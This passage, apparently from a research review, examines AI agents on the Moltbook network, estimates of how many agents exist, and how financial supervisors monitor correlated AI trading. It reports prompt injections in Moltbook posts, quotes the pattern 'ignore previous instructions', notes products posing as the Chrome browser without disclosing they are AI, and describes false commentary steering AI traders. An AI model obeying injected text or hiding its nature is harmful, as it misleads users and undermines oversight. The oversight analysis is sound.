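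*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) merged ten public collections, including an earlier version of this one, into a record of 148,335 agents from 27 January to 28 February. The merged record includes about 371,000 posts from 9 February, so the other collections may have filled the gap. About 96 per cent of that day's posts were short commands in a crypto-token trading system that had sprung up on Moltbook. Such commands make up 57 per cent of all posts in MoltNet, so an average over its posts describes token trading as much as conversation.

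Comments and votes were harder to collect. Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026), in *Let There Be Claws*, could download at most 100 comments per post, and the API gave them vote counts but not the voters' identities. The public data also did not record what each agent had read, so researchers could not see when a post influenced an agent that did not reply to it.

### Few replies in return

Holtz mapped a network of 5,981 agents, linking one agent to another if the first had replied to the second. The network's structure broadly resembles that of a human social network, with the average pair of connected agents fewer than three links apart. But the conversations do not resemble human ones, since agents left 93.5 per cent of comments unanswered and 34 per cent of all messages were exact duplicates.

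A common measure of conversation is reciprocity, the share of links that also run the other way. The studies report very different values.

| Study | Period in 2026 | Comments collected | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 27 to 31 January | 115,031 | 19.7% |
| Price and colleagues | 28 January to 8 February | 192,410 | about 1% |
| Feng and colleagues | 27 January to 28 February | 3.2 million | 2.9% |
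| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January to 9 March | 6.7 million | 3.3% |

Missing data explain some of the difference. If a collector catches each link with probability q, independently of the others, then

observed reciprocity = q × true reciprocity

because a link in the data counts as returned only if the collector also caught the one in the other direction. Price and colleagues gathered 20,040 posts. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, had 290,251 for nearly the same dates. If Price and colleagues caught links at the same rate as posts, about 7 per cent, a true reciprocity of 20 per cent would appear as 1.4 per cent.

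That can't be the whole explanation, because Zerhoudi and colleagues found only 3.3 per cent in a much fuller collection. Two-way exchange probably did become rarer as mass commenting took over, because an account that comments on thousands of posts creates many links that nobody returns. Ning Li found that four accounts wrote 32 per cent of the comments in a two-week sample, nearly all of them on 5 February. When two of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds.

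Zerhoudi and colleagues compare their figure with 22 to 60 per cent on human platforms. The 22 per cent comes from Twitter users who follow each other, which takes one click and no conversation.

### Did the agents change one another?

Feng and colleagues conclude that agents respond strongly to social rewards. For each agent, they calculated the share of its posts that came after its most upvoted one. This share was about 35 per cent among agents with little karma, the site's running total of approval, and about 60 per cent among those with the most.

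Much of this pattern could arise without any response to votes. If an agent writes n posts, and the most popular is equally likely to be any of them, the expected share that comes after it is

(n − 1) / 2n

or 25 per cent for an agent with two posts and 45 per cent for one with ten. Feng and colleagues note that the agents with the least karma had posted little, so chance alone would give them a low share. Only the excess above 50 per cent needs another explanation, and early posts may simply have had less competition for votes.

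They also found that 71 per cent of 9,214 agents strayed further from their profile descriptions after their most popular post. But agents in the same data drifted from their descriptions during their first week anyway, and an agent that took up token trading would have shown the same change.

Li, Li and Zhou used the kind of comparison that these tests lack. They define AI socialization as a change in an agent's behaviour that sustained interaction in an AI-only society causes, beyond any change that would have happened regardless. They converted each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that the distance between two posts shows how much they differ. They then took each agent's posts in consecutive batches, for example of ten, and checked whether the next batch moved towards the best-scoring 30 per cent of the current one and away from the worst-scoring 30 per cent:

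net progress = change in distance from the worst posts − change in distance from the best posts

A positive value means that the agent moved in the direction voters favoured. The values centred on zero and looked much the same after the researchers shuffled the scores among the posts. In another test, after agents commented on a post, their writing became no more similar to it than to a random post from the same day. The team also published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential accounts or notable posts, but only one drew valid recommendations.

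These tests could have missed some influence. They required two batches of ten posts from each agent, or at least 20 posts in under two weeks, whereas the median agent in Gautam and colleagues' archive posted four times in eleven weeks. The findings therefore describe heavy posters, which may be the most rigidly automated agents.

The two teams also mean different things by social behaviour. Feng and colleagues count a recognisable pattern in a community's posts as a norm, although a shared template can produce such a pattern. They also found reactions, including 305 complaints among the 886 posts that agents wrote about the token commands in communities devoted to other subjects. Hostile posts drew hostile comments 13.7 per cent of the time, compared with 3.6 per cent for other posts. A contentious subject could explain the hostility in both the post and the comments, and *Comparing Sentiment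 Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026) cautions against inferring causes from reply links.

Both sets of findings can be true, because an agent can react to the post in front of it and behave the next day as if it had never read it. The samples also differ, since Li, Li and Zhou's ends on 8 February, the day before the token wave, and excludes posts repeated more than 1,000 times. Whether influence lasts depends heavily on memory, and the studies conflict on this point. Li, Li and Zhou list memory among the agents' features, while Zerhoudi and colleagues say that none persisted between sessions. So far there is fair evidence that agents reacted to one another in the moment, but no convincing evidence of lasting influence.

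### Six changes to the instructions

Zerhoudi and colleagues take the bleakest view, arguing that Moltbook looked like a social network but did not function as one. In 91 per cent of threads with comments, the original poster never joined in. They attribute much of this to the checklist. They identified six changes to Moltbook's instruction files from 41 archived copies and compared activity before and after each change.

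On 8 February Moltbook limited new agents to three posts and 20 comments in their first 24 hours, and the average number of first-day actions fell from 33 to 4. The files had long encouraged agents to upvote good contributions, but the checklist did not include voting, and 97 per cent of comments received no upvotes. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard constraints work, unlike soft guidance.

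The evidence about guidance is weaker. Under a new checklist introduced around 1 March, agents were not supposed to post just because some time had passed. The researchers credit this guidance with cutting daily posts by almost half, though it set no limit. But their before-and-after comparisons also pick up the effects of unrelated events. For example, crypto posts in the largest community fell by 83 per cent after Moltbook banned crypto promotion there on 14 February, but the week before the ban included the token wave, so some of the fall would probably have happened anyway.

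The limit on new agents is still a clear case of correlated behaviour with a known cause, because one company's rule changed what tens of thousands of agents did. Anyone who studied only the posts might have looked for the cause in the agents' conversations. Dated copies of shared instructions would be just as useful for studying agents that buy or sell.

### Accounts, agents and people

Moltbook reported more than 1.5 million registered agents by 2 February, and *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) puts the number at over 2.6 million on 12 February. Far fewer ever wrote anything, as Gautam and colleagues had recorded posts from 175,886 agents by 14 April, less than 7 per cent of the 12 February figure.

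*Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the security firm Wiz, describes a database that anyone on the internet could read and alter. The database exposed 1.5 million access keys and 35,000 email addresses, and it showed that only about 17,000 people were behind the accounts, with roughly 88 accounts each on average. Ning Li notes that a simple script could register more accounts without limit. Gal Nagli of Wiz got credentials for posing as any agent, and told Fortune (2026) that there was no way to verify whether an agent or a person had written a post.

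Zerhoudi and colleagues, by contrast, found 106,916 X accounts linked to agents, nearly all with exactly one agent each, and concluded that Moltbook had no bot farms. That doesn't follow, because 98.8 per cent of those X accounts still had the default picture and the median number of followers was zero, so one person could have created many of them. The two counts also cover different populations. Wiz looked at the whole database within days of the launch, including accounts that never posted, whereas Zerhoudi and colleagues looked at the profiles they had collected by 9 March.

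Public posts can't settle the question, because each shows only an account name, a time and some text. Readers can't see who runs the account or which model, if any, it uses. Only 1.5 per cent of agents named a model in their profile. A list of which accounts follow which might reveal groups with the same owner, so Gautam and colleagues have withheld the list in their database while they assess the privacy risk.

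### Posts steered by people

Ning Li tried to detect human involvement from timing. An agent that works through a checklist on a schedule should post at fairly even intervals, while a person may prompt it at any moment. For 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li calculated

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

and classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. The first group contained 15.3 per cent of accounts and the second 54.8 per cent. Li also traced six themes that had made headlines, including a religion about crustaceans and manifestos against humanity. None of them began with a clearly autonomous account.

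However, irregular timing is weak evidence of a person. Suppose an agent posts every four hours for 20 hours and then, because the checklist has changed, every half hour for another 20. Its coefficient is about 1.24, which Li's method would class as human-influenced even though no person intervened. Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 busiest accounts that were still active, and took it as a sign of automation because many of those accounts acted more than once a minute.

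Li's main check used a 44-hour shutdown in early February, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall, as one would expect if attentive owners returned first. But Li also reports an unusually high share of autonomous accounts, 47.9 per cent, for 3 to 6 February, and attributes it to automatic agents not needing to be reconnected, which contradicts the explanation for the first result.

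People produced some of the most famous material. Li cites Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who found that several viral screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on the site. It is unknown how much of the rest people steered. Steering is also a matter of degree, since even an agent left to itself follows a personality file that its owner can write.

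### Translators for agent conversations

Four days after the launch, Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic argued in *Into the mist* that much of the internet would come to feel like Moltbook. He expects people to come across huge numbers of agents that discuss unfamiliar concepts in languages people don't understand and trade in currencies designed for agents. He thinks people will need "translation agents" to explain what is happening in such places and act on their behalf.

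Moltbook itself was hard to follow for more ordinary reasons. Li, Ma and colleagues classed 89 per cent of 122,438 early posts as English. A person could read any one of these, but not 20,000 a day, and the text did not reveal who had written it. A translator would help readers handle the volume but would not identify who wrote the posts.

A translator would also be an AI system that reads the same material as the agents it reports on, so that material could sway it too. Clark wants technology that gives people confidence that their translators will not be swayed by the agents they talk to. Gautam and colleagues flagged 9,247 posts, or 0.35 per cent, as prompt injections, meaning text that tries to make an AI reader follow the writer's instructions. At that rate, a translator reading 20,000 posts would encounter about 70 of them. The count relies on fixed patterns such as "ignore previous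 instructions", so it misses subtler attempts and may include harmless posts. A translator that used the same model as many of the agents might also share their mistakes.

Some monitoring doesn't need a translator. A search for the commands' fixed format finds the token posts almost perfectly, and timestamps revealed the four mass commenters. Programs that only count or match text can't be manipulated by what it says. When someone needs a summary, the translator could be denied the ability to post or spend money, and people could check samples of its work against the originals.

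### After Meta bought the site

Meta bought Moltbook on 10 March 2026. Gautam and colleagues saw no break in posting or commenting around that date. Their archive runs to 14 April, so the API still worked for them five weeks after the sale. They warn that changes to the site's access policies may affect later collection.

The posts they had already gathered are safer, because they published them under a licence that lets anyone copy and reuse the data. Zerhoudi and colleagues have released their collection too. Researchers can keep testing the existing claims about Moltbook's first weeks, but they would need continued access to study how agents respond to a new rule. Meta presumably also has records the API never provided, such as who cast each vote, but outsiders would need its agreement to use them.

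## Counting AI agents from tools, documents and chips

Nobody keeps a register of the AI agents at work in the economy. Moltbook had a list of accounts, though about 17,000 people were behind 1.5 million of them. No such list covers the agents that write code, answer customers or place orders. Researchers have made estimates using the tools that developers publish for agents, the documents that companies publish about them, and the supply of chips to run them. The results are hard to compare because they count different things, namely 177,436 tools, 30 products, and up to 1.9 billion agents running at once.

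### Tools published for agents

An agent needs a tool to do anything other than produce text, such as read a calendar or send a payment. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), released in November 2024, gives developers a common way to connect models to tools. A developer packages one or more tools in a small program called an MCP server, which any agent that supports the protocol can use. Many developers publish their servers, so outsiders can count them.

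Merlin Stein of the UK government's AI Security Institute collected MCP servers, which are programs that give AI agents tools, for *How are AI agents used?* The main source was GitHub, where programmers share code. Stein searched it for projects that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star, a user's mark of approval, and added servers from a directory called Smithery. Stein then removed duplicates and projects that were not working servers with clearly described tools, which left 19,388 of the 73,338 candidates.

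A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then sorted the tools by what they let an agent do. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, such as a file or a bank balance. The model also matched each tool to a task in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. Fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each checked 100 tools. They agreed with 81 per cent of the model's perception, reasoning and action labels and 78 per cent of its labels for the broad field of work.

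Stein estimated use from monthly downloads on the two main public sites for installing such software. Downloads are easy to count and serve as a proxy for how often agents call the tools, which outsiders can't see. Only 3,854 of the servers, about a fifth, had download data.

Software development and other IT work accounted for 67 per cent of the tools and 90 per cent of server downloads. Action tools rose from 27 per cent of use in November 2024 to 65 per cent in February 2026, mainly because of tools that control a web browser or a whole computer. The web summary of *How are AI agents used?* gives the starting share as 24 per cent, which barely changes the trend. Labelling mistakes could make these shares too high or too low, but they are unlikely to explain such a large rise unless the mistakes changed over time.

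Agents also increasingly help build the tools. Stein looked for traces of coding agents in the first month of each project's history, such as a note crediting one as co-author. The share of new servers with such traces rose from 6 per cent in January 2025 to 62 per cent in February 2026. The true share is probably higher, because developers can use a coding agent without leaving a trace. Some of the rise may come from coding agents signing their work more consistently.

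### Why downloads are not calls

A download records that someone installed a server. One developer might install a payment server once and let an agent call it 10,000 times. Another might download the same server to a new virtual machine every morning and never use it. Download counts would show the second developer as the heavier user. The counts also omit copies that companies keep on their own systems, servers that agents reach over the internet, and the ready-made connections that chatbot companies offer their customers. Stein warns that downloads may mostly show which tools developers are trying out.

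Smithery's usage counts gave a partial check on the download figures. IT tools made up about 80 per cent of uses there, compared with 90 per cent of downloads, so the download figures somewhat over-represent programmers.

The study also counts one installation of a server as one use of every tool on it, which gives more weight to servers with many tools. Suppose developers install two servers 1,000 times each, one with 20 tools for controlling a browser and the other with a single search tool. The study would count 20,000 uses of action tools and 1,000 of perception tools, an action share of 95 per cent. If browser servers have more tools than most others, part of the rise in the study's action share to 65 per cent comes from how tools are bundled into servers.

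Private tools are missing because the search covered only public projects. A bank that connects an agent to its own ledger has no reason to publish the connection on GitHub. The search probably undercounts the most consequential uses more than others. In high-stakes occupations, Stein found mostly tools for lower-stakes tasks, such as processing medical images rather than authorising prescriptions, and notes that riskier tools may exist in private.

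Public counts may also become less informative as agents change. An agent that writes its own tools as it needs them may never publish them. Agents can also use a browser tool for anything from reading the news to filing a tax return, so knowing that an agent has one tells us little about what it does.

### A trial with financial authorities

The institute also used the tool data in a trial monitoring project with British financial authorities, including the Bank of England. The authorities wanted early signs of agents making payments by themselves. Stein's count of public servers that could execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

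That is a 34-fold increase in payment servers, roughly in line with the 36-fold growth in public tools of all kinds over the same months. High-stakes financial occupations had more action tools than the study's general pattern predicted, but that pattern explained only about 3 per cent of the variation between occupations, so the excess is weak evidence that finance is special. The more useful finding was the concentration in cryptocurrency, where a mistaken transfer is hard to reverse.

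None of this shows that an agent has paid anybody. Stein recommends counting tools while regulators don't yet know which uses matter, then turning to interviews, surveys and companies' usage data. Tools can be published before they are widely used. A volunteer put a server for Google Calendar on GitHub in December 2024, four months before Anthropic built such a tool into its chatbot and eight months before OpenAI did.

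### Thirty products and their documents

For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) instead studied 30 agents closely, chosen from 95 candidates. Each agent had to be able to plan, use tools and change things with limited supervision. It also had to attract wide public interest or come from a large or otherwise prominent developer. For each agent, they tried to fill in 45 fields, including its legal owner, the model behind it, how a user can stop it, and how the developer tested it. They relied on public documents and developers' corrections and did not test the agents themselves.

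No public information was found for 227 of the 1,350 fields, or 17 per cent. The gaps were concentrated in safety, evaluation and social impact, where 135 of 240 fields were empty. If both counts define an empty field the same way, only 92 of the other 1,110 fields were empty, about 8 per cent. Developers therefore disclose far more about what their agents can do than about how they checked them.

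| Kind of agent | Number in the index | Safety fields with no public information |
|---|---|---|
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser agents | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Business workflow agents | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |

The business agents, which update customer records and handle sales or personnel tasks, had the largest gap. Many of their makers publish data security certificates instead of results from testing the agent. An empty field means that the researchers could not find evidence of testing, though the developer may have done some. Companies had four weeks to correct their entries, and only four of the 30 gave substantive comments.

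A more basic limit on using the index to count agents is that it has one entry for each product, however many copies are running. It also leaves out companies' internal agents, agents for a single field such as law, and anything that takes software engineering to set up. A looser definition gives a much longer list; Staufer and colleagues mention a website that lists more than 600 "agentic" products.

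The index helps explain why others struggle to count agents. For 21 of the 30 agents, the researchers found no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with an AI. Six identified themselves to websites as the ordinary Chrome browser. A shop that counted agent visitors from its own records would therefore miss some of them. Even customers may be unable to measure their own use, since 12 of the products offered no usage monitoring or only notified customers when they reached a limit.

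### From memory chips to agents

Tools and documents say little about how many agents could run. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, approached that question through hardware. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, start from high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, because its supply limits how many chips manufacturers can make. From projected memory shipments for 2025 to 2027 they work out how many chips equivalent to Nvidia's GB300 the industry could produce. Then

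number of agents = number of chips × agents that one chip can run at once

An agent here means one continuously running session of a model. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that the chips could support about 30 to 170 million agents using the most capable models. The range is 30 to 60 million for one of those models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The same chips could support 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model.

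Epoch AI also converts its agent counts into equivalent numbers of full-time workers. An agent that never stops runs for 168 hours a week, and a full-time employee works about 40, so each agent supplies the hours of 4.2 employees. The 1.9 billion agents therefore supply the hours of 8 billion workers, and the more capable ones supply the hours of 140 to 720 million. For comparison, Li and Bye cite an estimate of 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. Their conversion counts only hours, and they note that agents can work much faster than people but that the quality of their work varies.

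The choice of model alone changes the estimate from 30 million to 1.9 billion agents, a factor of about 60. The number of agents per chip also depends heavily on the hardware. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) introduced a benchmark that replays real coding sessions and measures how many a system can serve at an acceptable speed. In its first round, a GB300 chip handled 57.5 agents and an older H200 handled 1.4, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*. At those rates, 1.9 billion agents would need about 33 million GB300s, while the same number of H200s would support only about 46 million agents.

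The total also depends on the speed considered acceptable, because a chip can serve fewer agents when each must run faster. The benchmark's tiers range from 20 to 180 tokens a second for each agent, according to Forkast.

Counting chips without regard to their type would also understate growth. Jason Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

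### Capacity and use

Epoch AI's figures describe how many agents could run if the industry built all the chips, installed them in time and used them for nothing else. Companies also need chips to train models and answer ordinary chatbot questions. In a separate calculation of revenue, Li and Bye assume only 20 per cent of the computing power serves paying customers. Applying that share to the estimate for the most capable models gives 6 to 34 million agents instead of 30 to 170 million. Li and Bye also stress that demand may not grow fast enough to keep the agents in use.

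Outsiders know little about how computing capacity compares with demand. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), an earlier attempt to compare the two, estimated that Nvidia's newest chips in use at the end of 2025 could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second with a large open model. The low figure applies when each request contains 128,000 tokens for the model to read, as a long coding session might, and the high figure when it contains 8,000.

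The same analysis put demand at between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second, partly by assuming that every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple. Demand could therefore have been anywhere from 1 per cent of capacity (the lowest demand estimate over the highest capacity estimate) to 800 per cent (the highest over the lowest), so the chips could have been almost idle or far too few. Epoch AI can be more confident that demand is growing faster than capacity, at about tenfold a year compared with 3.4-fold.

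Some companies publish measurements of use, usually in tokens. On OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers reach many models, agents accounted for 7.3 trillion tokens and people for 1.4 trillion, according to *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026). Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) say in *AgentX* that long agent sessions now dominate the traffic on commercial AI systems. Token counts are a poor measure of how much work agents do compared with chatbots, because agents mostly reread what they have already seen.

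A simple case shows how fast rereading adds up. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps, each adding 1,000 tokens to its record, and reads the whole record at every step. It reads

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 1,275,000 tokens

although the record itself contains only 50,000. A task of 100 steps would take about 5 million tokens, four times as many for twice the steps. Providers save most of the computation by storing the results of earlier reading, but the tokens still appear in the totals.

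### A census of agents

Ayush Chopra, a doctoral student at MIT, has proposed that governments count AI agents in an "agentic census", as they count people. *The Invisible Economy* (Chopra, 2025) argues that official statistics track human employment but not how many agents are at work, what they can do or how they coordinate with people. Project Iceberg, the MIT effort behind the proposal, aims to identify agents, list their capabilities and monitor how they act on a catalogue of human skills.

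The counts would feed simulations that MIT calls Large Population Models, which represent millions of individual people. In Chopra's example, if coding agents reduced demand for software engineers in North Carolina, the restaurants and childcare centres that served those engineers would lose customers, and some workers would move. A simulation could trace such effects before they happened, provided someone knew how many coding agents companies were using.

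The project still lacks that knowledge. Its demonstration found potential automation pressure on $12.8 billion of economic activity and 116,000 workers in North Carolina. These figures describe work that agents might be able to do. Researchers can estimate this from job descriptions and tests of AI skills, so the figures would be the same however many agents employers there were running. Chopra writes that census data for agents do not exist, but in the same article presents the demonstration as the census already working, with real-time data on both populations.

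Chopra's argument about who holds the data is stronger. If only the companies that sell agents can see how many are running and where, they will learn of economic disruptions before the affected towns do. A public count would reduce that advantage, but reporting would have to be mandatory, since 26 of the 30 developers in the index offered no substantive comment even on a description of their own product.

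AI agents are harder to count than people in a census because it is less clear what to count. Chopra points out that a census works because people have addresses. Each person also exists in only one copy and persists from one count to the next, whereas a program can start a thousand copies of an agent, run them for a minute and delete them. If it did so once a day, a count at a randomly chosen minute would have a 1 in 1,440 chance of finding all thousand and would otherwise find none.

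### What to count

The table compares three invented deployments over one day. In one, a program runs 1,000 copies of an agent for a minute, and each copy checks five prices. In another, a purchasing agent runs all day and places 40 orders of $500 each. In the last, a company's payment agent runs for ten minutes and makes a single transfer.

| Measure | Price checkers | Purchasing agent | Payment agent |
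|---|---|---|---|
| Agents started | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Most running at once | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Average number running | 0.69 | 1 | 0.007 |
| Running hours | 16.7 | 24 | 0.17 |
| Outside actions | 5,000 price checks | 40 orders | 1 transfer |
| Money moved | $0 | $20,000 | $2,000,000 |

The price checkers lead on starts and actions, the purchasing agent on hours, and the payment agent on money. A standard result from the study of queues connects the counts of agents with their hours:

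average number running = starts per minute × average minutes that each one runs

The number of agents started in a country could double just because developers split jobs into shorter ones, even if the average number running at once did not change.

Counting the hours that agents run is useful for questions about chips, electricity or the amount of labour that agents might replace. These hours are fairly easy to collect, because the companies that host models already measure computing time to bill for it. But an agent can do far more work in an hour on a fast chip than on a slow one, and it can also spend that time waiting for a web page to load.

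Epoch AI's estimates show why it is risky to mix units. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) concluded in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* that OpenAI alone had the hardware for tens of millions of digital workers on a narrow set of tasks. A year later, Epoch AI estimated that all the chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million sessions of capable models. The two figures look similar because the earlier one counted the "human-equivalent" workers that Epoch AI thought the hardware could replace, rather than sessions.

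Counting actions is more useful for studying feedback loops, because actions are closer to what one system does to another. The actions need to be sorted by kind, since otherwise 5,000 price checks outweigh a transfer of $2 million. Measuring the money moved gives the large transfer more weight, but it can count the same money twice. If a buyer's agent sends $100 to a broker's agent, which forwards it to a seller, the total is $200 for one purchase. This measure also leaves out agents that screen job applicants or write web pages, because their effects don't pass through a payment.

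For judging whether agents might all move together, even a perfect headcount misleads. The variance formula, applied to N agents with an average correlation r, gives an equivalent number of independent agents:

equivalent independent agents = N ÷ [1 + (N − 1)r]

The average behavior of a million agents with a correlation of 0.01 varies as much as that of about 100 independent agents. A thousand copies with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to two independent agents. A useful count would therefore record which model and which operator are behind each group of agents, so that analysts could see how many separate sources of decisions there are. Nearly all the agents in the index rely on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which suggests that there are far fewer such sources than products.

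No single company could fill in the table. A model provider can count sessions and tokens but may not see what a customer's software does with the output. A tool operator can count actions, and a bank can add up payments but may not know which ones an agent started. The best plan is to collect a few of these measures from whoever already holds them and leave the total number of agents unknown. For finance, Stein suggests tracking agents' share of all transactions, how concentrated agents are in particular markets or at particular times, and how closely they move together. Those figures would show the price checkers' daily burst or a wave of identical orders, and collecting them requires only that a bank or exchange can recognise agents' transactions.

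## What financial supervisors know about AI systems acting alike

Financial supervisors can order firms to hand over records, so they are better placed than most to find out whether AI agents buy and sell together, but few were trying to in early 2025. A survey for the Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) drew 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. The Board coordinates the work of central banks and other financial authorities.

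A large majority of the authorities collected some data on how firms use AI, most often through surveys. Fewer than half collected it every year, and none collected it more often. Only a limited number looked for signs that AI was causing correlated behaviour in markets. A few asked firms to rank herding against AI's other risks, which records the firms' opinions about correlation but doesn't measure it.

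The authorities gave several reasons for having so little data. Firms define AI differently, so one bank might report a model it bought and modified as the supplier's, while another would report it as its own. Surveys cost money, and the firms that volunteer to answer may not be typical. Many AI suppliers are outside the reach of financial regulation. It is also hard to judge from a questionnaire how much the failure of a particular AI service would harm a firm.

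Correlation is harder still to monitor because supervisors have to separate AI's effect from other causes. If two banks sell the same bond on the same morning, the cause could be a shared model, that morning's news, or a rule that binds both banks. Some authorities also want their rules to be neutral between technologies, which makes it awkward to collect data on AI alone.

### Proxies for correlation

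A direct indicator would measure how AI models interact in a market, or how they behave together in a stress test. The Financial Stability Board says that no such indicators are available, so it proposes proxies:

- the number of institutions that use each popular model or the same training data
- statistical links between the adoption of AI in a market and the volatility or correlation of prices there
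- the degree of autonomy that firms give AI in important markets.

Counting users of a model is the easiest of these, but the hiring research gave mixed results on whether sharing a general-purpose model makes systems fail the same people. Statistical links are closer to what supervisors want to know. The Board cites a working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao that relates ChatGPT outages to changes in trading volume, price variance and the gap between buying and selling prices. An outage removes the model for all its users at once while the market stays open, which gives researchers a rare chance to see how those users affect trading. It does not show who the users are or whether they were trading in the same direction.

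The Board has found little evidence so far that AI-driven correlation affects market outcomes, but this is weak reassurance because so few authorities are looking for it. Other official work has also relied on indirect data. The International Monetary Fund's October 2024 study of AI in capital markets used confidential discussions with firms and a count of patent applications for AI in algorithmic trading. Patents show what firms are inventing but not how their programs behave from day to day.

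### Surveys and simulations in 2026

British members of Parliament accused the Bank of England of a "wait and see" approach and called for stress tests specific to AI. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the accusation in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026). She wrote that the Bank was analysing scenarios for AI's effect on the economy and markets, and working with foreign authorities to simulate when AI trading agents might herd and make a crisis worse.

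One such simulation is Project Logos, which the Bank runs with the Bank for International Settlements' Innovation Hub. It puts AI agents in charge of portfolios in simulated markets, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reports that in October the Bank was also considering a stress test of AI's effect on the sector.

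In a June speech, Breeden doubted that people could realistically check every action an agent takes (FStech, *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*). If they can't, supervisors need to know how many agents already act without such checks. The Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority asked firms about this in their fourth survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, which they published on 26 October 2026.

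Among firms that completed the full survey, 80 per cent used agents to support decisions that people controlled, and 46 per cent had agents that could act within set limits. Another level, conditional autonomy, was reported by 22 per cent, and 2 per cent had agents with broad autonomy. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the Financial Times, gives the number of full responses as about 100, so 2 per cent is about two firms. It also says that fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades within a year.

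Third parties provided 53 per cent of the AI systems that matter most at UK financial firms, according to Wraight (2026) in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*. Three suppliers accounted for 79 per cent of the cloud and computing relationships that firms listed. Only 24 per cent of firms said they understood third-party systems in depth, and 81 per cent relied mainly on the supplier's own assurances, according to 凤凰网. A firm in that position may be unable to tell a supervisor which model it shares with its rivals.

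The survey therefore covers two of the Board's proxies, autonomy and reliance on common suppliers, but firms report on themselves, and only every two years. In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee says that recent incidents have illustrated how hard it is to control agents, both individually and in groups. The committee still considers the use of agents in the most important financial functions to be limited.

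The Financial Stability Board has drawn up 12 practices for adopting AI responsibly. According to Business Quarter, they cover areas such as management oversight, testing and incident handling. Each firm can manage these areas by itself, so a firm could follow all of this advice and still sell at the same moment as everyone else.

### How alike language models trade

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) directly measured how alike language models act. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios, which varied the gap between a share's price and its true value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' views. They averaged five answers from each model to each scenario.

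Some agreement between traders is useful. If a share is worth $120 and costs $100, every sensible trader should buy, and their buying pushes the price towards its value. Ross and colleagues therefore estimated how strongly each model responded to the gap between price and value, and subtracted that response from its orders. What remained might reflect a tendency to buy rising shares or rely too heavily on analysts. They then checked whether these remainders moved together across models.

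The remainders of a single model had a variance of 0.021. Averaging over any number of similar models could reduce this only to 0.010, so the average correlation between different models' remainders was about 0.48.

Pairs of more capable models were more strongly correlated, and capability explained 48 to 58 per cent of the differences between pairs, depending on how it was measured. Having the same developer made no detectable difference. These results cast some doubt on advice to draw on several models, such as that in *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026), which warns that 21 portfolio-building agents on one base model could amount to a single hidden bet.

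The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks because the 21 pairs come from only seven models. Each model belongs to six pairs, so one unusual model affects more than a quarter of the data. The sample also included several small, cheap models, and its most capable, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, is no longer among the strongest. If correlation does rise with capability, 0.48 is probably too low for the models investors now use.

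Ross and colleagues also simulated a market for a single stock whose true value started at $100, jumped to $120 and later fell to $90. When language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random, the price followed the true value more closely, and it did so more with each increase in the proportion of traders that were models. Traders who act alike can evidently improve a market when they are right.

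The researchers then gave every agent eight pieces of commentary in each round, all stating that the reported value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. In markets with only AI traders, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times its level in markets with only random traders. Sonnet's orders pushed the price in the right direction only 42 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent when the commentary was mixed.

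This experiment shows how much damage a shared error can do, but not how likely one is. All the agents received the same false commentary, which also instructed them to trade on a lower value. Each market contained only one family of models, so the experiment could not test whether a mix of families would have resisted the false commentary better.

### The effective number of decision-makers

In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Saurabh Kohli (2026) uses the figure of 0.48 to study AI investment advisers, which form a view of the market for each client, choose a portfolio, check its risk and place the trades. Millions of clients may use these advisers, but the advisers run on a few models. Kohli asks how many independent investors those clients are equivalent to.

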